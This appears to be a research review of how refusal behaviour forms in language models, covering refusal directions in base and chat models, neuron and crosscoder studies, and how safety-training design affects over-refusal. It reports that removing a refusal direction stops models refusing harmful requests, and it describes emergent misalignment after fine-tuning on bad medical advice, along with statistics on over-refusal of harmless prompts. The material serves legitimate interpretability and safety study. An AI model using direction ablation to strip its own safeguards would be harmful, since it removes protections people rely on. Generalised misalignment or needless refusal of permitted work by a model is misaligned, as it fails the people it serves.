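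Some of these refusals may come from other chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and text scraped from the web after that date can contain its replies. Commenters on the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's had added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. They suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. A base model that learned to refuse from such text would reflect another model's safety training. It would still have learned to refuse before its own fine-tuning, but its refusals would not be evidence that ordinary human writing teaches a model to refuse.

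The web text in LLaMA 1's pretraining data dates from before ChatGPT's release, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. A base model can therefore refuse without contamination from ChatGPT's outputs. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, a chat model built from it, gave long moral explanations. One commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, so a model that predicts an assistant's next words will decline them too. This would also explain why the description of a polite assistant had such a large effect on Pythia.

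Developers can also deliberately teach a model safe behaviour during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attacks on a test of unsafe completions succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.9 and 1.0 per cent of the time against two versions trained with the reflections.

### Moving directions between base and chat models

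A base model and its chat version could both refuse, but through different mechanisms. Arditi and colleagues (2024) report in an appendix that four base models each expressed their chat version's refusal direction about as strongly as the chat version did. This suggests that fine-tuning used a pathway that already existed, but a base model could express the direction because it represents harm, without the direction causing any refusals.

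*Base LLMs refuse too* found that adding a refusal direction, from either the base or the chat model, made the base models refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the chat model's direction from the base model eliminated nearly all its refusals. The harmful requests covered many subjects, so in these two models refusals on different topics seem to have depended on the same direction before chat training.

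LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Adding directions still caused refusals, but removing them did not stop the base model from refusing. Removing Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but removing the base model's direction did not. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the mechanism more in this model, although LLaMA 1's replies were often so poor that general weakness might explain part of the difference.

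Du and colleagues tested the transfer in the other direction, from base models to chat models. The table gives the percentage of requests each chat model refused, with harmful requests in the first three columns of figures and harmless ones in the last two.

| Chat model | Unedited | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
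| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |

They conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly to the chat model. This is fair for Gemma and Llama, but not for removal in Qwen, where the base model's direction worked almost as well as the chat model's own. Their method can detect an inherited direction. When they used it to fit a direction for whether a statement is true, the base model's version steered Llama's chat model about as well as the chat model's own.

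In Gemma, the chat direction controls the base model, but the base direction hardly affects the chat model. Both results are possible if the two models use the same direction at different strengths. Suppose both models refuse when an activation extends more than 4 units along a direction d, and that harmful prompts produce activations that extend 4.5 units in the base model and 10 in the chat model. The chat model's difference in means recovers d exactly, so removing it stops refusals in both models. The base model's difference in means has a cosine of only 0.5 with d, because it mixes in other differences between the prompts. Removing a direction with cosine c from an activation that lies along d leaves 1 − c² of its extent, or 75 per cent here. The chat model's 10 falls to 7.5, so it keeps refusing, while the base model's 4.5 falls to about 3.4, so it stops refusing. Poor transfer from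 a base model is therefore weaker evidence of a new mechanism than it seems.

The case for a new direction is stronger in OLMo, a family of models whose developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the OLMo-3 7B chat model with the direction that separates the same kinds of request in the base model. Their cosine was 0.155, which is about twice what he would expect from unrelated directions given how the activations vary, but far from a match. Directions fitted to different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low figure. The base model's direction also wasn't moving toward the chat model's. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, it stabilized while its cosine with the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

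In the same model, the directions for moral content were almost in their final pretraining position by the end of that stage. Fine-tuning on example answers then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they hardly moved afterward. The refusal direction changed by about 81 degrees (a cosine of 0.155), so a general 40-degree rotation would not account for it. The comparison may still exaggerate how new the refusal direction is, because the chat model's direction is measured at a chat-template token that would have been of little use to the base model.

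Labunets also found that an OLMo base model refused little, and that removing the refusal direction fitted to it had a negligible effect. After the first stage of fine-tuning, which used example answers, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed closely aligned with the final one through the later stages, though removing it had more effect in the later models.

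### Which neurons and features change?

Herring and colleagues compared individual neurons in eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the chat models' refusal rates from 78–93 per cent to 2–58 per cent. In the base models, the same edit mostly changed the topic of the text.

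Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing structure for telling harmful from harmless prompts into a "refusal gate". The results from removing the neurons support this only weakly, because the base models refused just 2 to 35 per cent of the prompts to begin with. Removal did lower the rate in Qwen2.5 72B, the base model that refused most often, from 35 to 21 per cent. Amplifying the neurons is a better test, and they report that it never made a base model refuse. However, the examples they give all come from one request, about picking a lock.

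The existing structure is also less specific than the conclusion implies. In Llama 3.2 1B, 82 per cent of the 200 most discriminating neurons were in the last three layers of the base model, and 87 per cent in the chat model, but neurons chosen for questions about capital cities and for grammar were concentrated in the same layers. Most of the refusal neurons also differed between the base and chat versions, with only 17 of 200 shared in Llama and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5 3B. The overlap is still more than chance, since two random sets of 200 from the roughly 24,600 neurons in Llama's last three layers would share fewer than two on average.

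That turnover is weak evidence about the pathway that leads to refusal. Neurons in the last layers help choose the next word, and a base model that continues a question produces different words from a chat model that declines it. These neurons could therefore change even if everything before them came from pretraining.

Minder and colleagues looked halfway through the network instead, at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base and chat models together. Each latent has one activation value but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the base model's direction is close to zero in length, the latent seems to represent something fine-tuning added.

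It can look that way by mistake. The usual training penalty may shrink the base direction to zero when the base model uses the concept only weakly, or the crosscoder may rebuild the same concept in the base model from other latents. To check, the researchers calculated how much of the latent's chat direction best explained each model's activations. They called these amounts β_base and β_chat and took the ratio

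ν = β_base / β_chat.

If the best amounts are 0.9 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.9 and the latent is present in both, however short its base direction is. If the base amount is only 0.05, the latent is nearly specific to the chat model. Many of the 3,176 latents that a standard crosscoder had marked as chat-only were also present in the base model. A different training method avoided most of these errors and still found several refusal latents specific to the chat model, each responding most strongly to different triggers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have added more than one refusal feature to this model.

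### Harmful-request features in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model's representations of specific harms might feed into a general refusal pathway. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers, made of 30 million features that are each active on few inputs. For a given prompt, they kept the original attention patterns, added error terms for whatever the substitute missed, and calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word. These contributions form an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than Claude itself, the researchers then changed some of the features in Claude to see whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

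One prompt asked Claude to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude declined because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, although it would write an advertisement for either one alone. The researchers traced the refusal back from the word "I", which is how Claude usually begins an apology.

They also estimated connections between features that hold across prompts, and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer security, upstream of a general feature for harmful requests. The specific features were mostly active on text like that in pretraining data, while the general ones were active when a person made a harmful request in a chat. An intervention on another prompt supports the link. Strongly activating a feature for making a bomb also activated harmful-request features and could make Claude refuse at once, whereas activating features for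 the word "bomb" in general never made refusal the most likely reply.

This resembles the shared intermediate step that efficient laziness predicts, but several dozen features, rather than one, consistently influenced refusals across 200 harmful prompts. These features were strongly connected and fell loosely into several groups, which the researchers took as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

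Lindsey and colleagues infer the role of fine-tuning from dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, in which they found very few refusal features. They suggest that the model learns many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general harmful-request features. But pretraining text contains few harmful requests to a chatbot, so such dictionaries would probably lack refusal features whether or not the base model had them. A direct test would be to run the base model on the same chat prompts and look for the general features there. The method is also limited because the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs do not explain why attention moves information where it does.

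Later work on released models suggests that some refusals have features of their own. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a Chinese model, and found a feature for refusing copyright requests in GPT-OSS-20B only. Suppressing it stopped these refusals, and strengthening it made the model treat harmless questions as requests for copyrighted material. Copyright rules depend on company policy, so a base model is less likely to have learned to refuse these requests than dangerous ones. But the paper compared two finished models, so the feature could still come from pretraining, and it could lead into a pathway that other refusals share.

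Recognising harm can also change a model's reply without making it refuse. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues) describes a model that answers a question correctly, but picks a wrong option when the prompt suggests the user will use the answer to cause harm. If the same concept of harm leads to both refusals and these wrong answers, it does more than trigger refusals.

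### What inheritance means for efficient laziness

Reusing an existing pathway is cheap, so evidence of inheritance does not count against the idea that fine-tuning economises. In the earlier cost example, connecting an inherited unit that responds to all 16 topics cost only 0.5, compared with 4 for building a shared one. If that unit already pushes the model towards refusal with a weight of 0.4, and needs a weight of 1, fine-tuning has to add only 0.6, at a cost of

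½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

Fine-tuning that makes the smallest possible change would strengthen an existing refusal pathway rather than connect existing parts into one, and would do either rather than build one from scratch. Base models refuse some requests before safety fine-tuning, which is evidence that fine-tuning didn't build the pathway, at least in Qwen 1.5 and probably in Gemma 2. This is still consistent with efficient laziness, because fine-tuning that makes small changes would use a pathway that already exists.

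The new direction in OLMo is also compatible with efficient laziness. The cosine between refusal directions compares what the two models write to the residual stream, not how different topics lead to that output. Fine-tuning could connect an inherited concept of harm to a new output direction. This would take 0.5, still far less than 16 separate routes would take. It is also close to what the wrapper view would predict for refusal, with existing concepts connected to a new response. The LLaMA 1 base model already had a refusal response too, so fine-tuning may have added a second way to refuse alongside the existing one.

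Efficient laziness would explain less if pretraining had already grouped fraud with weapons, because it would account for fine-tuning's use of that grouping but not for the grouping itself. The same argument might apply to pretraining, since a model that predicts many refusals in its training text also has to give similar replies to different requests. But a general concept of harm also helps to predict news reports, court judgments and the plots of novels, so pretraining could have produced it even if the training text contained no refusals.

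## Does changing the safety training change the representation?

Fine-tuning may inherit a concept of harm, but the training data determines the response it attaches to that concept. Efficient laziness holds that requests share a pathway because their training replies are alike. If so, making the replies less alike should reduce the sharing. Researchers have varied the training method, the wording of refusals, the amount of safety data and the labels on refusals. Each change has some effect, but most of the studies either measured only behaviour or changed several things at once.

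### Training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared plain imitation, imitation with written reasoning and a preference method called ORPO, starting from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In each of the nine resulting models, the researchers fitted a refusal direction at every layer, using the difference in means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then compared the directions between models trained from the same base.

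In all three families, the directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning training. In Gemma, the cosine between the imitation and preference directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers. The choice of prompts doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because directions fitted to resampled prompts had cosines above 0.9, except in Qwen's early and middle layers, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

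The way the direction's strength changed across layers also depended on the training method. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages, relative to the typical length of an activation, peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30 under imitation and preference training. It grew gradually through the network under reasoning training.

These differences do not simply follow how well the models refuse. On a benchmark of harmful requests, many of them disguised, Llama gave unsafe answers 34.3 per cent of the time after imitation, 6.7 per cent after reasoning training and 1.2 per cent after preference training. The reasoning and preference versions were the closest pair in behaviour, but the imitation and preference versions had the closest directions.

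To find the components responsible for refusal, the researchers also copied individual components' activations from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one and measured how much of the preference for refusing disappeared. A score of 1 means that all of it disappeared, and a negative score means that the component had been suppressing refusal. In Llama, one late MLP layer scored 0.90 after reasoning training, whereas the largest effect after imitation came from an attention head that scored −0.33. In Gemma, every component tested scored between 0.24 and 0.47 after imitation or preference training, but the scores were mixed after reasoning training, with one MLP layer at −0.44. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effects regardless of the training method. Which components matter most therefore depends on the base model as well as on the training.

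Imitation and preference training both teach the model to give ordinary refusals, so the similar directions they produce are consistent with efficient laziness. But the reasoning condition changed both the training method and the replies. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, which made the replies longer, and the trained Gemma and Qwen models then wrote a block of reasoning before answering both harmful and harmless prompts. Just before replying, the model is about to start reasoning in either case, so a direction that partly reflects the first words of a refusal would change for that reason alone.

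A refusal direction can reflect the words that refusals open with. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* examined a late-layer direction in Qwen3 1.7B that separates "don't know" refusals from wrong answers. The ten tokens it favoured most were all forms of "as", because nearly all of these refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff". Opening words probably don't fully explain the reasoning result, though, because the reasoning-trained Llama often refused direct harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its direction still differed.

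The training data also differed more than the design suggests. Preference training needed paired replies, so it used 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. All runs used the same random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ.

More importantly, the study compared the representation between models and did not fit a separate direction for each topic, so we can't tell from it whether fraud and weapons requests share a pathway in any of the nine models. The direction's effect on refusal also varied. Adding it cut unsafe answers from 36.0 to 17.2 per cent in the reasoning-trained Gemma, but only from 32.4 to 30.8 per cent in the reasoning-trained Qwen.

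### Stock refusals and explanations

*Refuse without Refusal* varied the replies more directly. For 256 harmful prompts, the researchers split each safe reply into a stock refusal statement and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained four base models on different versions of these replies, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless prompts in the table contain alarming words, such as "blow up" in a question about balloons.

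| Safety replies used in training | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Harmful prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then explanation | 40 | 2 |
| Refusal statement alone | 46 | 3 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 45 | 2 |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then explanation | 55 | 2 |
| Explanation alone | 65 | 2 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 75 | 4 |

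The polite opening does not refuse anything, but it caused nearly as much over-refusal as a refusal statement did. The safety replies' shared opening seems to matter. Varying the refusal statement removed part of the effect.

Explanations kept their advantage over refusal statements when the two were about the same length, so length does not explain the results. After the researchers cut each explanation to its first sentence, the replies averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the refusal statements, and the models still answered many more of the harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements alone. The advantage also held in the other three base models and with up to 2,048 safety examples. Training on explanations alone may make models slightly less safe, since Llama's compliance with a second set of harmful prompts rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

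A plausible reason is that a fixed opening lets the model decide whether to refuse by its first word, using anything that tends to distinguish safety prompts from ordinary ones, including alarming vocabulary. The model has to use more of the request to write an explanation that names the requested action. This would link a common response to a crude trigger, but not necessarily to a shared pathway, because a model with a separate keyword detector for each topic would also refuse too many harmless requests.

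A further experiment gives some support to the idea of separate detectors. The researchers added the refusal statement only to replies whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and left the rest as explanations. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88 per cent, while its answers to prompts about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed.

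The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with harmless prompts containing that word fell from 60 to 36 per cent when it was the chosen word, but also to 42 per cent when any of the other four was chosen. Only the 6-point difference, or three prompts out of 50, can be due to the word itself. On the whole, the results fit Lucas Beyer's picture of keywords that switch the model into a refusal mode, although they don't show whether the keywords all lead to the same internal mode.

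The researchers did not measure a refusal direction, so their evidence about the models' inner workings is indirect. They blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. After training with refusal statements, the word that mattered most was a risky one in 48 of 79 harmless prompts. After training with explanations alone, it was a word relevant to the prompt's meaning in 78 of the 79. But explanations often begin by naming their subject, so the first word would depend on the prompt's subject in any case.

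They also found the same pattern without any training, by giving base models a few example conversations in the prompt, two of them about safety. Llama answered 83 per cent of the alarming but harmless prompts when the safety examples contained only explanations, and 59 per cent when they also contained refusal statements. No weights changed, so a saving in weights during fine-tuning can't explain this version of the effect. Pretraining seems to have already given the model a tendency to extend a stock response to prompts that look similar.

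### Varied openings

Labunets measured the representation while varying only how refusals begin. The reasoning behind the experiment starts from the signal that the first word of a refusal gives during training. A model scores each token t by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector w_t. If the training reply begins with token r, and the model currently gives each token the probability p_t, then a step of gradient descent on h moves it along

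w_r − Σ p_t w_t.

This push points towards the vector for r and away from the average vector of the words the model currently predicts. If every refusal begins with "I", every refused prompt gets a push towards the same vector. With 16 different openings, the pushes point in up to 16 directions.

To measure how concentrated the resulting activations are, Labunets used the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's components divided by the largest squared strength. In the earlier example with 16 topics, the stable rank of the responses is 1 if they are all identical and 16 if they are all at right angles. For the intermediate case, in which any two responses have a cosine of 0.8, it is

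(13 + 15 × 0.2)/13 ≈ 1.2.

A stable rank close to 1 can therefore hide many small topic-specific components.

In the main training experiment, Labunets taught a chat model, OLMo 2 1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every run used the same questions, but the number of different first tokens in the refusals varied between runs, from 1 to 4, 8, 12 or 16. Labunets stopped each run once the model refused at least 60 per cent of the time. With more first tokens, the activations behind the refusals had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means stopped fewer refusals.

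This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether similar replies cause a shared representation, because the prompts were fixed. However, the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the new refusals could have used an existing pathway. The runs also needed different amounts of training to reach the threshold, and the effect of removing the direction changed considerably during training.

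A further problem is that Labunets measured activations just before the reply, and the stable rank rose most clearly in the middle and late layers. Activations there will differ if the model is about to write different words, even if the decision to refuse is the same. The result is therefore also what we would expect if topics share only an output.

The openings were also assigned at random, so nothing in a chemistry question predicts which one goes with it. For any new question, the best prediction is a probability of 1/16 for each opening. A single shared component could produce this same distribution for every question. The higher stable rank may therefore come from the model memorising which opening went with each of the 40 questions. Efficient laziness predicts a real loss of sharing only when the reply depends on the topic.

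### More safety data and similar prompts

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute over-refusal to repetitive refusals, but their main experiment varied the amount of safety data. They first showed that the replies in three safety datasets are repetitive, with 5 to 15 per cent of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 20.5 per cent in ordinary instruction data.

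They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with increasing proportions of safety examples. The reported rate of false refusals rose from 63 per cent with no safety data to 97 per cent with only safety data. A rate of 63 per cent is hard to believe for a model trained without safety data, so the trend is more informative than the rates. Over the same range, one of the main axes along which activations varied turned away from the corresponding axis in the model trained without safety data, and the cosine between the two fell from 1.0 to 0.75.

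The study measured the representation, but the axis it measured describes how activations are organised in general and may not control refusal. Adding safety data also reduced the amount of ordinary data and changed the set of prompts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of repetitive wording.

Liu and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that they say penalises activations that vary along only a few axes. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered on one over-refusal test rose from 51 to 86 per cent. But the printed formula rewards this concentration of variation instead of penalising it. If they trained with the formula as printed, the improvement contradicts their explanation that concentration causes false refusals.

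Refusals could also spread between prompts because the prompts are similar, whatever the replies look like. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that training on one harmful prompt makes the model refuse others because it represents them similarly. For example, a model might be more likely to refuse when the score w · x is higher, where x is a prompt's activation. Suppose a training step on a fraud prompt adds 0.1 times that prompt's activation to w. If the fraud prompt is at (2, 1), a weapons prompt at (2, 0) and a recipe request at (0, 1), the step raises the weapons score by 0.4 and the recipe score by 0.1.

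In the study, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10 per cent in the early and middle phases of fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B. This is a change in behaviour, but the argument predicts it, since even the recipe request in the example moves slightly towards refusal.

On this account, a shared direction can form even if training doesn't favor simpler wiring, because pretraining had already placed the prompts close together. The similarity of the replies still matters, because if the weapons prompt needs a different reply, later training on it will have to undo part of what the model learned from the fraud prompt.

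### Refusals labelled by category

Developers can make refusals differ by topic by labelling them in training. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin a refusal with a special token, including a version with five tokens for different categories of request. An operator running the model can suppress one category's token, or allow it only when its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. This changed refusal rates for individual categories, so refusals could be controlled at least partly separately. The experiment did not test whether the categories had separate representations.

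Some evidence suggests that changing the safety training changes the representation. Khindkar and Povarova report that Alagharu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with category tokens, found separable directions for the categories, and used them to control several kinds of refusal. By contrast, Joad and colleagues studied models without such tokens and found that steering along nearly any category's direction increased refusals in general.

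The comparison is between different models and training data, so the labels may not be the only cause. Each label is also a different first token, so a category's direction might largely reflect the label the model is about to write. In that case, the directions could be separate just before the reply even if the model made a shared decision to refuse at an earlier step in its computation.

The cost example gives a more precise prediction. Suppose there are 15 topics in five categories of three, and each category has its own response at right angles to the others. The mapping has five components of strength √3, so the minimum cost is

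5√3 ≈ 8.7.

A single response for every topic would have a penalty of √15 ≈ 3.9, and 15 separate routes would have a penalty of 15. When each category has its own response, the network with the lowest penalty shares a route within each category but not between categories. If researchers assigned topics to categories at random, sharing that matched the categories would be good evidence that the response causes the sharing, because an inherited concept of harm would be unlikely to match an arbitrary grouping.

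### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only the similarity of the replies and then tested whether different topics still depended on the same upstream step. An experiment that did so would start from a base model that rarely refuses and use the same prompts, the same number of examples and replies of equal length and quality throughout. It would compare three sets of replies:

- **Common wording:** every topic receives the same refusal.
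- **Shuffled wording:** many different refusals, assigned without regard to topic.
- **Topic wording:** each topic has its own refusal.

Shuffled wording is a necessary control because it varies as much as topic wording but does not train the model to treat the topics differently. The researchers would repeat each condition with several random seeds. They would then fit a direction to fraud prompts in the middle layers, well before the layers that determine the response's opening words, and test whether removing that direction also stops refusals of weapons requests.

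If common responses cause the sharing, removing the fraud direction should stop most weapons refusals after training with common or shuffled wording, but fewer after training with topic wording. If the direction transfers equally well in all three cases, the sharing probably comes from pretraining, or the model represents the decision to decline separately from its wording. Adding topics that the base model does not associate with harm would help distinguish these two explanations.

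The refusals would also need to differ in more than style. The researchers could check this before training by comparing the base model's activations on the refusals.

The training doesn't need much data, since *Refuse without Refusal* found clear differences in over-refusal with only 256 safety prompts. It would be reasonable to start with the same models, add replies tied to topics, and run a causal test in the middle layers. Experiments on small networks can control the similarity of responses more exactly, but they can't show how a pretrained model would use the concepts it already has.

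## Has the cost advantage of a shared pathway been measured?

Nobody seems to have measured this advantage for refusal. A direct test would train one model to refuse through a shared pathway and another to refuse equally well through separate ones, then compare how efficient the two solutions are. Researchers have done something close to this for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers about one subject makes a model misbehave on many others. Others have calculated how fast shared pathways learn, or have watched pathways form in small transformers that later learned a toy version of refusal. The studies of refusal in real language models measured how far it spread or which neurons it used, but not its efficiency.

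### Which pathways learn fastest?

Saxe and colleagues, whose theory treats learning as a race between pathways, calculated how much faster shared pathways learn. Suppose a network trains on all 100 routes between 10 input domains and 10 output domains. Given the same weights and error, the middle weights change 100 times as fast in a pathway that serves all 100 routes as in a pathway that serves one, and the input and output weights change 10 times as fast. If one network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one fits the data first and leaves little error for the others to learn from.

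A shared pathway reliably prevailed over separate ones only when training covered about 40 per cent of the routes, both in the artificial task and with altered images. That figure doesn't apply to refusal, where every topic leads to much the same output.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the theory to networks with ReLU units, whose pathways switch on and off depending on the input. In one task, a network could separate four examples with a straight boundary, which needed two pathways, or with a more complex boundary, which needed four. A straight boundary was possible whenever there was any gap between the two classes along one input. But the trained networks behaved like whichever arrangement learned faster, which was the one with four pathways when half the gap was below about 0.82. "Efficient" can therefore mean either learning fastest or using the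 fewest pathways, and these can favor different solutions.

In a larger task, the network had to give the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The network's context-specific pathways were each active in two of the three contexts, so it had formed neither a single pathway nor a separate one for each context. Each of these pathways produced some wrong outputs, which the others cancelled. Adding contexts or layers strengthened this reuse of pathways across contexts. If refusal training worked similarly, one pathway might handle requests about fraud and weapons while another handled weapons and self-harm. Neither study tested refusal or a language model.

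### The order of pretraining

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found that the order in which a network learns two tasks can affect whether they share a pathway. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. Each input contained four strings with answers, from which the network had to work out the rule and answer a fifth. In some inputs the answer was always the string's first symbol, and in others it was always the last. For example, the answer for "jaegm" was "j" if the examples paired "kqzbn" with "k", and "m" if they paired it with "n".

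In balanced training, half the inputs followed each rule throughout. In unbalanced training, 90 per cent of the inputs followed the copy-last rule at first, and this share gradually fell to 50 per cent. All 100 networks with unbalanced training learned to apply both rules to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced training did. The rest mostly memorised their training data. Bruijns and colleagues used only the successful networks in the comparisons that follow.

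They tested the pathways in two ways. In the ablation test, they replaced the output of the second attention block with its average, which removed anything specific to the input. In the patching test, they changed the answers in the four examples to follow the other rule, so the network gave the wrong answer for the original rule. They then restored one activation from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

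recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (original accuracy − corrupted accuracy).

They restored either the keys in the second attention block, which help determine where later tokens attend, or the input to the second MLP layer. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Test | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last | Unbalanced, copy-first | Unbalanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
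| Accuracy without second attention block | 51.9 | 42.9 | 2.1 | 99.1 |
| Recovery from restoring keys | 99.8 | 99.3 | 81.2 | 39.0 |
| Recovery from restoring MLP input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 89.3 |

After balanced training, both tasks depended on the same keys. After unbalanced training, copy-first depended mainly on the keys and copy-last mainly on the MLP layer, with some overlap. Recovery after unbalanced training varied a lot between networks, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 points.

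The unbalanced networks seem to have learned copy-last as a default and copy-first as an exception to it, so the two tasks may not have separate pathways of equal standing. Without their second attention block, these networks scored almost exactly 2 per cent on copy-first. A network that always copied the last symbol would score 2 per cent, because the first and last symbols match by chance in 1 string in 50.

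Bruijns and colleagues then trained the networks to output a refusal token on one task while answering the other, which made up 10 per cent of the data. Networks with unbalanced pretraining rarely refused the wrong task. Those with balanced pretraining often refused it early in fine-tuning but later recovered. Further patching showed that refusal used the components that had mattered most before fine-tuning. These were the keys after balanced pretraining, and both the attention block and the MLP layer after unbalanced pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore reused existing pathways, as efficient laziness would predict, but the reuse caused refusals on the task the networks were being trained to answer.

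The link between separate pathways and selective refusal was much weaker in deeper networks. Across many training settings, the correlation between how specialised the components were and the peak rate of over-refusal was −0.70 in two-layer networks and −0.21 in four-layer networks. Specialisation would then account for about half of the variation in peak over-refusal with two layers and 4 per cent with four.

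### Can cost explain an effect of order?

Both groups of networks finished pretraining on an even mix of the two tasks and solved both with about 99 per cent accuracy. If training always found the most efficient wiring, both groups should have ended with the same one, unless the two wirings were equally efficient or training stopped before the less efficient one could change. Outside those two cases, the efficiency of the final wiring can't explain why the groups differed.

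The size of the change needed at each step might explain it. A network that already copies the last symbol may need only a small change to add an exception, whereas a network that starts with both rules has no default to build on. This is plausible, but Bruijns and colleagues did not compare the sizes of the weights or of the changes. Without such measurements, one could call any wiring that training produces the easiest one to reach at the time.

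Order had a lasting effect in their other experiment too. They trained small transformers on invented profiles of people, some of which broke rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder", and then fine-tuned them on profiles that followed the rules. When violations were rare early in pretraining and common later, the transformers followed the rules better after fine-tuning than when the order was reversed. Before fine-tuning, those trained in the reverse order had done better.

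The copying tasks also differ from refusal because they need different answers, whereas efficient laziness is about many topics that need the same one. The experiment is therefore more relevant to why refusal spreads to harmless requests than to why fraud and weapons requests share a pathway. But it does suggest another reason for the shared pathway. Pretraining mixes text about fraud and weapons throughout, and a language model may represent both topics through common components because it learned about them at the same time.

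### General and narrow solutions in emergent misalignment

The closest direct measurement is by Soligo, Turner and colleagues in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on medical questions about 60 per cent of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. They asked why it had not learned to give bad advice only about medicine.

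Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that misbehaved only on medical questions. With enough good advice to stop the general misbehaviour, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on other subjects did work. The change was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The model trained with this penalty gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

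The researchers trained a general and a narrow solution in each of three forms. One was a single vector added to the activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a small trainable matrix of limited rank, in this case 1 or 32. They compared the solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency:** They multiplied each trained change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution usually needed a smaller change to reach its best loss, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's best.
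- **Stability:** They replaced a trained change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, this gives 0.8x + 0.6y, which is as long as x if y is. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.
- **Reversion:** They removed the penalty from the narrow solution and continued training. It turned into the general solution.

This comparison is the kind of evidence that efficient laziness needs, because it looks at two working solutions instead of inferring a preference from the one that training produced. However, the narrow solution had to satisfy an extra penalty, which would be expected to make it fit the medical data less well. A different method might have found a better narrow solution. The two solutions also reached different losses, so the comparison doesn't separate size from performance.

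A commenter on the post suggested why the general solution fits better. A narrow model has to detect that a question is medical, and a failure to do so can be very costly in cross-entropy loss. Suppose it gives the target word a probability of 0.9 on 95 per cent of examples and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is

−0.95 ln 0.9 − 0.05 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.45.

A general model that always gives the target word a probability of 0.7 has a lower loss of about 0.36. Another commenter doubted that a capable model would often fail to recognise a medical question. If the first explanation is right, the general solution does better because it needs no detector, which is a different advantage from having smaller weights. The same could apply to refusal, because separate detectors for fraud and weapons would each have to be reliable.

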